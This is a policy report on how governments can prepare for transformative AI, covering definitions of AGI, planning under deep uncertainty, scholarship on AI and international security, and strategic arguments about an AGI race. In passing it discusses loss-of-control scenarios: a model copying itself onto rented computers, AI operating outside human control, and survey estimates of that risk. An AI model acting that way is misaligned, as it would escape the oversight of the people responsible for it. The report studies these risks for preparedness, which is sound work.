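# How states can prepare for transformative AI: historical analogy, wargaming and capability assessment

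## Why preparing for transformative AI is hard for governments

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on society and power would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Governments know something about preparing for floods, epidemics and wars because they have been through many of them and kept records, but they have no such experience with AI systems that outperform people at nearly everything. Researchers in security studies, emergency planning and AI policy have begun to work out what a state could do in advance, and much of that work comes from RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation.

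In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked a US Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity what the government would do if a leading AI laboratory announced that its next model could produce the equivalent of a million computer programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human ones, "at the touch of a button". Mitre worried that such a workforce could upset the balance between those who attack computer networks and those who defend them. If the laboratory told the government a month before release, officials would have to decide whether to believe it and whether to ask for a delay, and they might not know which of them had the authority to ask.

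### What the terms mean and how far AI has come

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level. Whether the laboratory's model would count depends on which definition the officials use. Mitre's requires human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, require a system to match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report on one of RAND's crisis exercises, notes that some researchers require AGI to do every intellectual task a person can, while others care most about how quickly a system could become superhuman. A system that could do the work of a million superb programmers, but no medical or legal work, would not be AGI under Negele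 and colleagues' definition. It might come close for researchers who care most about speed, since programming is a large part of building better AI.

Disagreement about what AGI means can affect policy recommendations. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in a companion report also called *Infinite Potential*, describe exercises in which a company claimed to have reached AGI. Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought was left to act, which depended on what each of them took AGI to be.

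The term "transformative AI" avoids part of the difficulty because it refers to AI's effects without specifying its abilities. The laboratory's model could transform the world without being general. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every domain, but American official documents now use the word much more broadly. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use, according to the *Fact Sheet* (White House, 2026). The order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still writing "AI". A federal paper on "SI" may therefore concern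 only the models people already have on their phones.

On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, issued a joint statement with two other federal cybersecurity offices. They wrote that the newest models had shown they could solve some of the most complex open problems in mathematics, and that AI was bringing "the most significant and rapid technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution". Their description of present-day AI is close to the definition of transformative AI.

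Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and kept their methods to themselves. AI companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, so officials who judge the state of AI by the products on the market will underestimate it.

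### Deep uncertainty

Governments mostly prepare for emergencies by predict-then-act planning, in which they rank risks and prepare for the highest-ranked. They usually rank by expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. This works tolerably well for river floods. But suppose one expert puts the chance of the million-programmers call in the next two years at one in ten, and another puts it at one in ten thousand. For the same damage, the expected harm differs by a factor of a thousand. That is enough to move the risk from the top of a national list to the bottom, so its rank depends on which expert the planners happen to ask.

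Deep uncertainty is a situation in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities of possible outcomes, or even on what those outcomes are. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that AI is a clear case. Expert timelines differ by orders of magnitude, new abilities can appear abruptly, and nobody can say in advance how a system will fail. The list of possible outcomes is also open-ended. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, discuss challenges ranging from AI takeover and new weapons of mass destruction to the governance of space and the moral standing of digital minds. Their last entry is "unknown unknowns", to which planners cannot assign a probability.

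A government can correctly identify a major risk and still prepare poorly for it. An influenza pandemic was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the pandemic that came in 2020 was caused by a coronavirus, and the preparations had not allowed for its spread by people without symptoms. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that this omission made the response ineffective. That conclusion puts a lot of weight on one missing assumption, since the response had other problems too. But the planners' measures did depend on a detail they got wrong, even though they were right to expect a pandemic.

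Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, the classified analysis behind the public register, also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with an assessed likelihood below one in 100,000 per year. The laboratory's model would be left out if it were three years away, however bad the consequences.

An if-then commitment specifies who will take what measure if a model passes a given threshold of dangerous ability. Such commitments rely less on forecasts because nobody needs to know when a model will pass the threshold. Several AI developers have adopted them voluntarily. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the published thresholds differ a good deal between companies and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one.

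The companies themselves may be unsure what their models can do. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its own framework, in one of its models. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), an article for the campaign group ControlAI, pairs this announcement with a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for such ratings. A real telephone call may therefore be vaguer than Mitre's, with the laboratory saying only that it cannot rule out having a million programmers.

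### The case for contingency plans

Smith and colleagues start from a premise in Joel Predd's paper *Riding the Coming Wave* (2025): the effects of AGI could be so large, and are so uncertain in form, that the US government probably cannot deal with them mainly through rules made in advance. They think policy is more likely to grow out of responses to crises and particular incidents. If so, the useful preparation is to write contingency plans and build the means to carry them out. Such a plan, often called a playbook, sets out who does what and with what authority. For the million-programmers call, a playbook would name the official who answers, the testers who go to the laboratory, and the law under which anyone could postpone the release.

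The claim that governments will struggle to prepare for transformative AI is itself a forecast, and the evidence for it is historical. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) recall how events overturned the plans of three American presidents: George W. Bush after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Barack Obama during the Arab uprisings, and Joe Biden when Russia invaded Ukraine. They argue that in each case policymakers could see the underlying forces but had mostly failed to plan for the hardest form those forces might take. These cases illustrate the argument but are weak evidence for it, because Chorev and Predd chose them for being famous surprises. The examples don't show how often contingency plans help and how often they go unused.

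A second argument for preparing does not rely on history. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd grant that timelines and technical paths are uncertain, but treat AI that matches or exceeds human abilities as a "technically credible possibility". Assuming otherwise, they argue, would leave the country without ideas when AGI arrives. The reasoning resembles the case for insurance, since thinking ahead takes little effort compared with the harm of being unprepared. But the same reasoning applies to every credible catastrophe, and officials have limited time, so they still have to consider likelihood when deciding which plans to write first.

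Mengesha and colleagues propose a partial solution drawn from research on decisions under deep uncertainty. Planners can look for measures that work across many different futures, and for ones that give low-cost protection against the worst futures, then revise their choices when events reach signposts agreed beforehand. A measure that helps in many possible futures and does little harm in the rest is called a no-regret action. Defence planners in the United States and flood engineers in the Netherlands already use similar methods.

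The cryptography episode of December 2026 is a small example. When the AI companies reported their discoveries, the government could recommend new encryption standards that were already available. Cryptographers had designed them against a different danger, future quantum computers. On the day of the joint statement, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Replacing vulnerable encryption helps no matter who or what learns to break it, whereas the influenza plans did not work across different threats in this way. A hostile state with a million programmers would be a harder case, because no agency has a replacement ready for all the world's faulty software.

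Advance rules are still useful. In Mitre's example, the laboratory announces what it has. Without a duty to report, a government might learn of the model from the news or from people it has harmed. Some governments already require companies to report serious incidents, and a rule like this lets a government know when to start its contingency plan.

Preparing differs from predicting and from preventing, though writers on AI often do two of these at once. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the coming years, tries to predict: "our goal is predictive accuracy". Its sequel, *AI 2040*, is mainly about prevention. In it, Larsen, Dean and colleagues (2026) recall their earlier forecast that the race to build AI smarter than humans would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and propose that humanity delay superintelligence until 2040. Girven writes of RAND's exercises that "the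 goal is not prediction but preparedness". *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also focuses on preparedness. It recommends measures to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, rather than measures to win the race or slow it.

A forecaster estimates when the telephone call will come, an advocate of prevention wants an agreement that no laboratory will train the model, and a planner works out what happens after somebody answers. The advocate and the planner disagree mainly about whether a response could still work by then. If Larsen and colleagues are right about where the race leads, a playbook for the day after is of little use. RAND's own researchers allow for this possibility, since one of the questions on RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* page is what practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligent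 system.

### What the officials would need to know

The officials with the laboratory on the line have several questions, and no single method answers them all.

- Is the claim true? It bundles together a claim about quality (the top 1 percent, but at which tasks?), one about quantity (a million at once, on whose computers?) and one about ease of use. Assessment of models, in which testers set an AI system tasks and measure what it does, is the method for this. The officials would want the same for foreign systems, which they usually cannot test. Participants in the exercises of Predd and colleagues had to judge both an American company's claim and the timetable of a Chinese programme.
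- Would being first matter for long? A first-mover advantage is a lasting gain in power for whoever reaches a given level of AI first. Mitre describes one route to it, a cyberattack so complete that the victim cannot strike back. Strategic theory can work out what would have to be true for that to succeed, and what a rival who feared it would do.
- How quickly could anyone put a million programmers to use? Mitre argues from the history of military innovation that adopting a technology well has counted for more than inventing it. Historical analogy, an inference from a past case to a present one based on likenesses between them, is the way to test whether that holds for AI.
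- How will others react when they find out? A rival may act on what it believes the model can do, and the belief may be wrong. In a wargame, players make decisions in an unfolding scenario, under rules and with consequences. It can bring out reactions that nobody at the planning table had thought of, though not how probable they are.
- What can the government actually do? Somebody has to check which agency would own the problem, whom it must consult and what the law allows. This is an assessment of the state's own means, and it needs no forecast. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a model that copies itself onto rented computers: to imagine it happening today is enough to see who would notice, and whether anyone could order the machines shut down.

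Estimating how much time is left involves several items on the list. The estimate would draw on tests of the model, intelligence about rivals and some theory of what a lead is worth, and it would still be a judgement.

The first and last items on the list both concern "capability", but in different senses. A model capability is something an AI system can do, such as finding an unknown flaw in a bank's software. A response capability is something a government can do in a crisis. Mengesha and colleagues describe each response capability as a function applied to a target. For instance, "contain" applied to "compute" means that the state can cut a dangerous system off from the computers it runs on. They use "capacity" only for how much of a response capability a given government has. RAND's writers use "capability" for both senses without marking the difference. Mitre uses it for an AI's ability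 to find holes in enemy defences, while the participants described by Smith and colleagues wanted rapid analysis capabilities for the government.

The two also need different lead times. Testers can begin measuring what the model does once the laboratory has called. Governments need far longer to arrange the legal power to delay its release and the staff who understand it well enough to advise on a delay. In a small pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, the raters judged that most of the response capabilities they examined would not be available in time unless they were prepared in advance.

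## What scholarship on AI and international security covers and where it is thin

A government preparing for transformative AI could start with existing academic work on technology and war, much of which comes from international relations (IR), the field that studies how states deal with one another. IR scholars have written a good deal about AI, but mostly about narrow AI, meaning systems that do one kind of task, such as spotting a tank in a satellite image. Far fewer have worked on AI that could replace a million programmers.

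### The literature reviews

Two reviews from 2024 map the field, but neither is a systematic review, with search terms fixed in advance and results counted. Bode (2024), in *AI Technologies and International Relations*, gives one scholar's reading of the literature, organised around whether AI has forced IR scholars to develop new concepts. Baele, Bukhari and colleagues (2024), in *AI IR*, collected short essays by seven authors and called the literature "thriving yet still fragmented". Both show what scholars argue about, but not how many work on each subject.

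According to Bode, IR scholars who took up AI early in the century studied autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without further human involvement. Their interest widened as armed forces began using AI to sort data and advise commanders. Bode finds four established themes:

- the balance of power, including whether American and Chinese efforts to lead in AI amount to an arms race;
- governance, where governments broadly agree that existing international law is not enough but have mostly produced declarations and guidelines;
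- disinformation;
- ethics.

Most of this work uses IR concepts that predate AI. Burton's essay in the same journal issue, *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines*, defends one of them, the security dilemma, in which one state's weapons frighten others into arming too. Bode also finds three emerging themes: rethinking what technology is, looking beyond the idea of an arms race, and identifying everyone who helps govern AI. The first could matter a great deal for advanced AI. Bode observes that strategists tend to treat technology either as a neutral tool or as a force with its own logic that states can only adapt to. An AI system that escaped its owner's control would not fit either view very well.

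*Charting AI IR*, Baele and Bukhari's opening essay in the 2024 collection, divides the literature into work on war, on law and norms, and on strategy. It concludes that AI has so far sharpened existing rivalries and inequalities without overturning the international order, because the states best placed to use it were already dominant. This conclusion is about the AI of the early 2020s. The collection was already becoming dated when it was published in May 2024, since one of its essays describes "the first three years of the 2020s" as the present.

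The closest thing to a count came two years later, when Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, looked for papers that tested AI systems on foreign-policy work such as negotiation, sanctions or crisis response. They screened 79,954 records of papers published between 2018 and April 2026, drawn from AI conferences, AI governance research and writing close to statecraft. Keyword searches of titles and abstracts narrowed these to 1,370, which a language model then assessed, and twelve papers qualified. A check of 500 rejected records found none that had been wrongly excluded.

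The ratio makes the neglect look worse than it is, because most AI papers have no reason to mention diplomacy. Twelve is still very few when governments are already trying out such systems. But Pozniak and Sania counted tests of AI as an instrument of foreign policy, and nobody seems to have made a similar count of studies on how AGI would affect relations between states.

There also seems to be no poll of IR scholars on the subject. A regular American poll tries to contact every IR scholar in the country, but *Snap Poll 24 Report* (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues, 2026), published in March, covered the Iran war.

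The best substitute is a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (2026), collected 362 responses from foreign-policy experts. 46 percent of respondents expected only a few actors to be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, and 54 percent expected dozens. Hardly anyone chose the middle of the scale. In a companion article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, Brandt and Segal suggest that the two groups disagree about whether better AI will keep requiring more computing power. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61 percent expected only a few actors, compared with 32 percent of those 65 and over. The older group was also the largest, so a younger panel might well have reversed the overall result.

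### OpenAI's interviews with national security leaders

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, which itself builds advanced AI, is the most direct attempt to say what strategists need to know about the technology. It draws on interviews with 18 senior figures, including former deputy national security advisers, retired generals and directors of nuclear weapons laboratories. None felt able to predict how AI would change international security. Many thought the decisive question was whether armed forces could absorb it. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared armed forces to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

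Pruet and colleagues describe three ways AI could change relations between states and list technical questions about each that AI developers could help answer.

| Pathway | Technical uncertainties | What depends on the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence and the use of force | When will AI speed up militarily important science? How much cheaper will it make cyber, chemical and biological attacks? What would let it out-plan human strategists and negotiators? | Whether current defence plans still work, and who can do large-scale harm |
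| Resources for national power | Will computing power become a decisive resource? How far will a country's capacity to run AI shape its economy and armed forces? How much computing and research does each threshold of ability need? How will costs change? | Which states can keep up, and how fast abilities spread |
| Understanding rivals | Can AI work out secrets from information nobody protects? How good is its advice when data are incomplete or deceptive? How much will it shorten decisions? Could major discoveries happen in a data centre almost unseen? How well will it predict and shape behaviour? | How long secrets last, and how easily states misread each other |

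Pruet and colleagues use submarines as their main example. The United States, Britain, France and Russia keep nuclear missiles on submarines because an enemy cannot destroy submarines it cannot find. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. The next ten years would then produce a hundred years of progress at the old rate, so by 2040 the science would reach the level planners had expected in 2130. Pruet and colleagues put 2130 fifty years after the planned retirement of America's new Columbia-class submarines, which implies a retirement date of about 2080. In 2040, the last of the twelve boats would not yet have made its first deployment.

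The factor of ten is an assumption, although it matches the ambition of Microsoft's chief executive, quoted in the paper, to fit 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. The example depends on the size of the speed-up. With a threefold speed-up, the science of 2040 would be what planners expected in 2060, well within the period for which the boats' designers had to plan anyway. The speed-up has to exceed five before the science of 2040 is more advanced than what planners expected by the boats' retirement date.

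AI could plausibly make submarines easier to detect by improving superconducting sensors. These sensors are extremely good at picking up the magnetic disturbance of a metal hull, but they need intense cooling. AI might help chemists find materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, which would make the sensors practical at sea. In February 2026 Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough. Even with the right material, people would still have to build the sensors, spread them across an ocean and connect them, and AI cannot speed up all of that tenfold. Submarine designers could also use the same AI to make submarines harder to detect. The example is more useful for finding out which number matters than as a warning about submarines in particular.

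Later events already bear on two other entries. Pruet and colleagues listed codebreaking among the scientific advances that could upset deterrence, and asked whether AI could make important discoveries in a data centre with little visible to outsiders. Ten months later, the public learned of the weaknesses in internet cryptography because Anthropic and OpenAI chose to announce them.

OpenAI sells the technology whose importance the paper describes, and one of the 18 interviewees is the company's chief economist. The recommendations suit the company fairly well. Pruet and colleagues want governments and AI laboratories to work more closely together, and propose that states track how much computing power they have for running AI and how quickly they could mobilise it. None of this makes the paper's twelve questions bad, but none is about whether a state or company could lose control of its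 own AI. The paper mentions that danger only when summarising someone else's work.

### Is work on superintelligence thin?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that IR scholars studying AI and war have focused "overwhelmingly" on narrow AI. They give no count, but their footnotes provide some support for the claim. They cite articles in *Survival*, the *Journal of Strategic Studies* and the *Texas National Security Review* on military AI, but rely much more on books, a RAND collection, online essays and unpublished papers when discussing a race to AGI. Pruet and colleagues' list of widely cited works on AI and security also draws on work outside journals. It contains two RAND publications, a popular book by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and three long texts published online, but no journal articles.

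So the claim holds for IR journals but not for writing on superintelligence in general. Philosophers have debated superintelligence in their own journals since at least 2010, and forecasters have produced enough work on AGI to warrant a separate review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Three language models wrote most of the first draft of that RAND report under human direction. The gap may also be closing. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 university-press volume on the geopolitics of AI that has a chapter on AGI and was published too late for either of the 2024 reviews to include.

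Think tanks and research institutes produce much of the research on AI and international security, often with philanthropic money. RAND paid for Sarma and colleagues' report out of operating income and gifts from donors. Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute, joined RAND in commissioning the papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported a survey of American security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), another think tank. Without a count, nobody can say what percentage of the work is philanthropically funded. Most of the best-known security work on AGI was published outside journals.

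The main advantage of this is speed. RAND also reviews its reports internally and states that donors have no influence over findings. Donors can still influence which questions get studied, and that is harder to see from any single report. The group of people involved is also small. OpenAI's 18 interviewees included RAND's president, the director of Perry World House, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who co-wrote the foreword to the IST survey. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro 2026) records that Jim Mitre of RAND gave the keynote when IST presented the survey results. Agreement among these publications is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their contributors were unconnected.

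### Where the gaps are

The well-covered subjects are autonomous weapons, rivalry between the United States and China, and nuclear command. On nuclear command, scholars have worked out how AI could give earlier warning of an attack and how a chain of automatic decisions could start a war nobody wanted. Rendall and colleagues point to a precedent in "dead hand", a Soviet system for automating launch decisions.

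Some topics are well covered but lack good evidence. In an essay that follows Baele and Bukhari's, Christopher Whyte, Scott Cuomo and Benjamin Jensen criticize much IR writing on AI for deducing the effects AI must have on war from the technology's characteristics. They saw the same habit in early scholarship on cyber conflict, when experts warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". They expect institutions and social factors, which researchers can already observe, to matter more than the technology.

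Habit is only one obstacle to testing. Pozniak and Sania point out that a diplomat's possible moves are practically unlimited, that rivals hide what they want, and that officials disagree about what counts as success. Governments also keep the most important uses of AI secret. Researchers can still test smaller tasks within foreign-policy work, as Pozniak and Sania recommend.

Most countries barely appear in this literature. Baele and Bukhari quote Eugenio Garcia, a diplomat, who found large parts of Africa, Asia and Latin America "completely absent" from the debate on rules for military AI. All 18 of OpenAI's interviewees had made their careers in American posts. Of the respondents to CFR's survey who gave a location, 84 percent were in North America and under 1 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. Yet a middle-sized state that hosts data centres, or depends on a foreign company's model, would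 have its own decisions to make in an AI crisis.

The neglect of Chinese-language work may matter more for the United States. The 2024 reviews draw mainly on scholarship in English, so they present Chinese strategists largely through other people's analysis. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. Much American policy depends on whether that is right, and an obvious way to check is to read what Chinese officials and scholars write for each other.

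Loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot easily regain control, has received more attention from technical and policy organisations than from IR scholars. Examples are *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, and *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), IST's study of warning signs. Practitioners take the danger seriously. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports an IST survey of 111 people, 87 percent of whom had served or were serving in the US government. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent. They disagreed deeply, with the middle half of answers running from 15 to 75 percent. The sample was not random, and people already worried about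 AI may have been more willing to answer the survey's more than 70 questions.

The same respondents saw no institution able to act on a warning sign of lost control, and named speed of response as the biggest gap in defending against AI threats. IR scholarship offers little on either problem. Governance, as Bode uses the term, is mainly about which rules states should adopt, but officials handling an incident need to know who can act immediately. Most work on crisis response comes from RAND and a few other organisations rather than from academic journals.

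### Whether scholars should study AGI at all

Some scholars think the scarcity of work on AGI is healthy. In 2019 Johnson, who writes on AI and nuclear strategy, argued that speculation about superintelligent machines was drawing attention away from more urgent and plausible dangers. Lindsay, a security scholar at Georgia Tech, is much blunter in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), rating the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 as "approximately zero". Lindsay argues that definitions vary so much that writers can claim AGI will bring both order and chaos, and that contradictory premises can support any conclusion. Lindsay adds that AI companies and defence contractors profit from the excitement, and points to ordinary problems to study instead, such as commanders who trust automated advice too much, or a financial crisis if investment in AI collapses.

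The point about interests is fair and applies to OpenAI's paper, but it shows why people might exaggerate, not that they are wrong. The estimate of nearly zero depends on a demanding definition, which requires a single system to surpass people in every area. Mitre's million programmers would not have to meet it. Lindsay also argues that computers cannot supply the judgement that war requires because they do not care about anything. That may limit what AI can do in command, but a model does not have to care about anything to find a flaw in a power company's software.

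Sarma and colleagues concede to sceptics that AGI forecasters have almost no past forecasts to check themselves against, and that rewording a survey question can move the expected date by ten to fifteen years. But they argue that defence planners don't wait for agreed probabilities. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan because it is plausible and would be terrible, and Sarma and colleagues think they should treat AGI the same way. The comparison is imperfect because planners know where a Taiwan war would be fought and roughly what forces each side has. For AGI, they would have to invent much of the scenario and could easily get it wrong.

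In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Weisiger (2025) uses what scholars know about past wars to ask what would follow if somebody built AGI, without taking a position on whether it is close. Weisiger concludes that AGI's military advantages would be real but easy to overstate, and that pursuing it would be destabilising mainly if leaders overrated those advantages. Lindsay's list of ordinary problems includes almost the same danger, miscalculation by people who expect too much of AI. Scholars can study those expectations now, whether or not they believe AGI is coming.

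## What strategic theory says about a race to AGI

Strategic theorists deduce what states will do from assumptions about what those states want and know. They can do this even though nobody has data about AGI, but if an assumption is false, the conclusion may well be false too, even when the reasoning is careful. Whyte, Cuomo and Jensen complain that scholars deduce AI's effects from its supposed characteristics. Their complaint applies to much of this work, so it helps to look for the assumption on which each argument depends.

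The five papers that Perry World House and RAND published together in September 2025 are useful here because their authors disagree. The editors imposed no common definition of AGI, and the timelines range from about two years to thirty.

### Is speed or uncertainty the greater danger?

Kreps, a political scientist, argues that the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got. From 1945 to 1962, American and Soviet leaders were deeply unsure of each other's forces and intentions and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps thinks AI is harder to watch than missiles because the important progress happens in code, data and private computer clusters. A quick race could therefore be safer than a slow one, as long as governments can follow it through published test results and estimates of computing power. Once AGI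 exists, it might calm crises by forecasting how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks speed is the problem. He expects computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Developers sometimes used to hold a finished model back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had days or weeks to examine one. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax safeguards if competitors did. Brundage fears that armed forces will cut corners in the same way, which could lead to a "flash war" in which automated systems on both sides react to each other faster than anyone can intervene. The superpowers had years to develop hotlines and doctrines for nuclear weapons, but the balance in AI could shift within weeks.

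Kreps and Brundage describe different races. Kreps's is fast and fairly open, and the argument depends mostly on that openness. Kreps admits that a state that reveals its progress while its rival conceals its own may end up worse off. So the disagreement depends on whether competition destroys openness, as the volume's editors also point out. Brundage has some evidence from companies' behaviour, but it concerns how long they test their models, not how much they reveal. The cryptography announcement of December 2026 doesn't resolve the disagreement either, because the two companies were only partly open.

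### Would the first state to reach AGI gain a lasting advantage?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains how a lead in AI could become permanent. Suppose a company builds an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, and runs 10,000 copies of it. Multiplying the two gives the equivalent of a million researchers. Even if they sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. The state that controlled these AIs might then invent weapons faster than its rivals could copy them.

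Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two advantages a state could gain from winning the race. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it overpower rivals, for instance with a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure, but would leave their nuclear deterrent intact. A "strategic monopoly" would also neutralize that deterrent.

Fearon argues that the second prize is out of reach. Nuclear weapons allow a state to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To change this, AGI would have to enable either a strike that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. The strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers and bombers almost simultaneously, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. The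 defender could add decoys, move forces at random or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country in advance. If AI made the oceans transparent, as in Pruet and colleagues' submarine example, the nuclear powers could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

Fearon also objects to how people argue about AGI. If writers can give it any ability that physics allows, it can defeat every defence, and the discussion resembles Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. Fearon prefers to ask what even a superintelligence could not do. For example, it could not predict a general's coin toss in a closed room or be certain that a complicated operation would work the first time. These limits are sensible but loose. Fearon suggests protecting nuclear command links with both strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. The weaknesses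 that AI companies found in 2026 make the encryption less reassuring, but the printed codes would still work because they do not depend on a mathematical problem being hard.

The argument is much weaker against the possibility of subnuclear dominance. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, won by the side willing to run the higher risk of nuclear war, even if its conventional forces are weaker. Nuclear deterrence therefore protects a state's vital interests, but a government could hardly threaten nuclear war over stolen trade secrets or a week of power cuts. Fearon accepts that early users of AGI might seize marginal territory, but worries more about small groups using it to make biological weapons.

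Weisiger extends the sceptical case to conventional war. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on a deception that could have ended with the attackers cut off and surrounded. AGI might have found the best plan available, but that plan could still have failed. Successful weapons also prompt countermeasures, such as the jamming and netting used against drones in Ukraine. And even after military victory, the United States could not impose the governments it wanted on Afghanistan and Iraq.

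Other sceptics doubt that any lead would last. Vaynman and Volpe, in the RAND volume, expect the major powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects many small steps, with AI far more advanced in some fields than in others, so that no single moment would let a state impose its will. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, agree that gradual progress would probably not give any state a decisive advantage, because rivals could keep up or interfere, and they think only a sudden leap would do so.

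The sceptics have the stronger argument about disarming a nuclear power, because the attack fails if even a few of the defender's weapons survive. The argument about cyber and economic power is less settled. It depends largely on whether AI can advance AI research faster than rivals can copy or steal the results, which theorists cannot deduce from how states behave.

Mueller points out that leaders will act on what they believe about AGI, even if Fearon is right about the facts. They will launch a preventive attack only if they are frightened enough to want one and judge that it would leave them better off than waiting. Deterrence usually prevents such attacks, but Japan's leaders went to war in 1941 because the alternative looked worse. In RAND's crisis exercises, Predd and colleagues found that participants who saw a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response.

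Mueller sorts the ways of preventing such an attack into three groups: protecting the targets, threatening retaliation and reassuring the rival. These can conflict, because a state cannot both harden its data centres and leave them exposed as a sign of good faith. Threats of retaliation also work badly against an attacker who expects to stay hidden. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential. China might not want to attack, since it could let American companies develop AGI first, steal what it can and concentrate on using the technology better.

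### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think fear of a rival's AGI could keep the peace. They call this idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which any attack would bring devastating retaliation.

1. A state that gets close to superintelligence endangers the others either way. If it loses control of the system, everyone is at risk, and if it keeps control, its rivals are at its mercy.
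2. States that care about survival will therefore act before the project succeeds.
3. Sabotage is easier than protection. Burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders or hackers could still get at it.
4. Every state can foresee this, so none makes an open bid for dominance.

The sabotage would come in stages. Spies would first find out what the rival was doing. Hackers or bribed insiders might then quietly spoil a model's training. Next, the attacking state would launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then fire missiles at data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues believe states are already close to this situation without any treaty. They prefer it to unrestricted development, a voluntary pause or a single dominant project,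 including an international one like the Baruch Plan for atomic energy.

Mazarr thinks intelligence about a rival's progress in AI will rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that most AI companies are easy to spy on, since a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to get in. States could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues speculate that an AI inspector might eventually read a laboratory's code on site and report only whether the laboratory complied. These measures would probably reveal a huge training run, but they seem less likely to reveal a new algorithm that a few people are keeping secret.

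It is also unclear when a state should attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to separate destabilising projects from ordinary AI services, but they give no precise test and list defining thresholds among the problems with no purely technical solution. On their account, a project is in danger as soon as any rival finds the risk unacceptable. The most nervous state would in effect set the limit for everyone, and other states might not know what that limit was.

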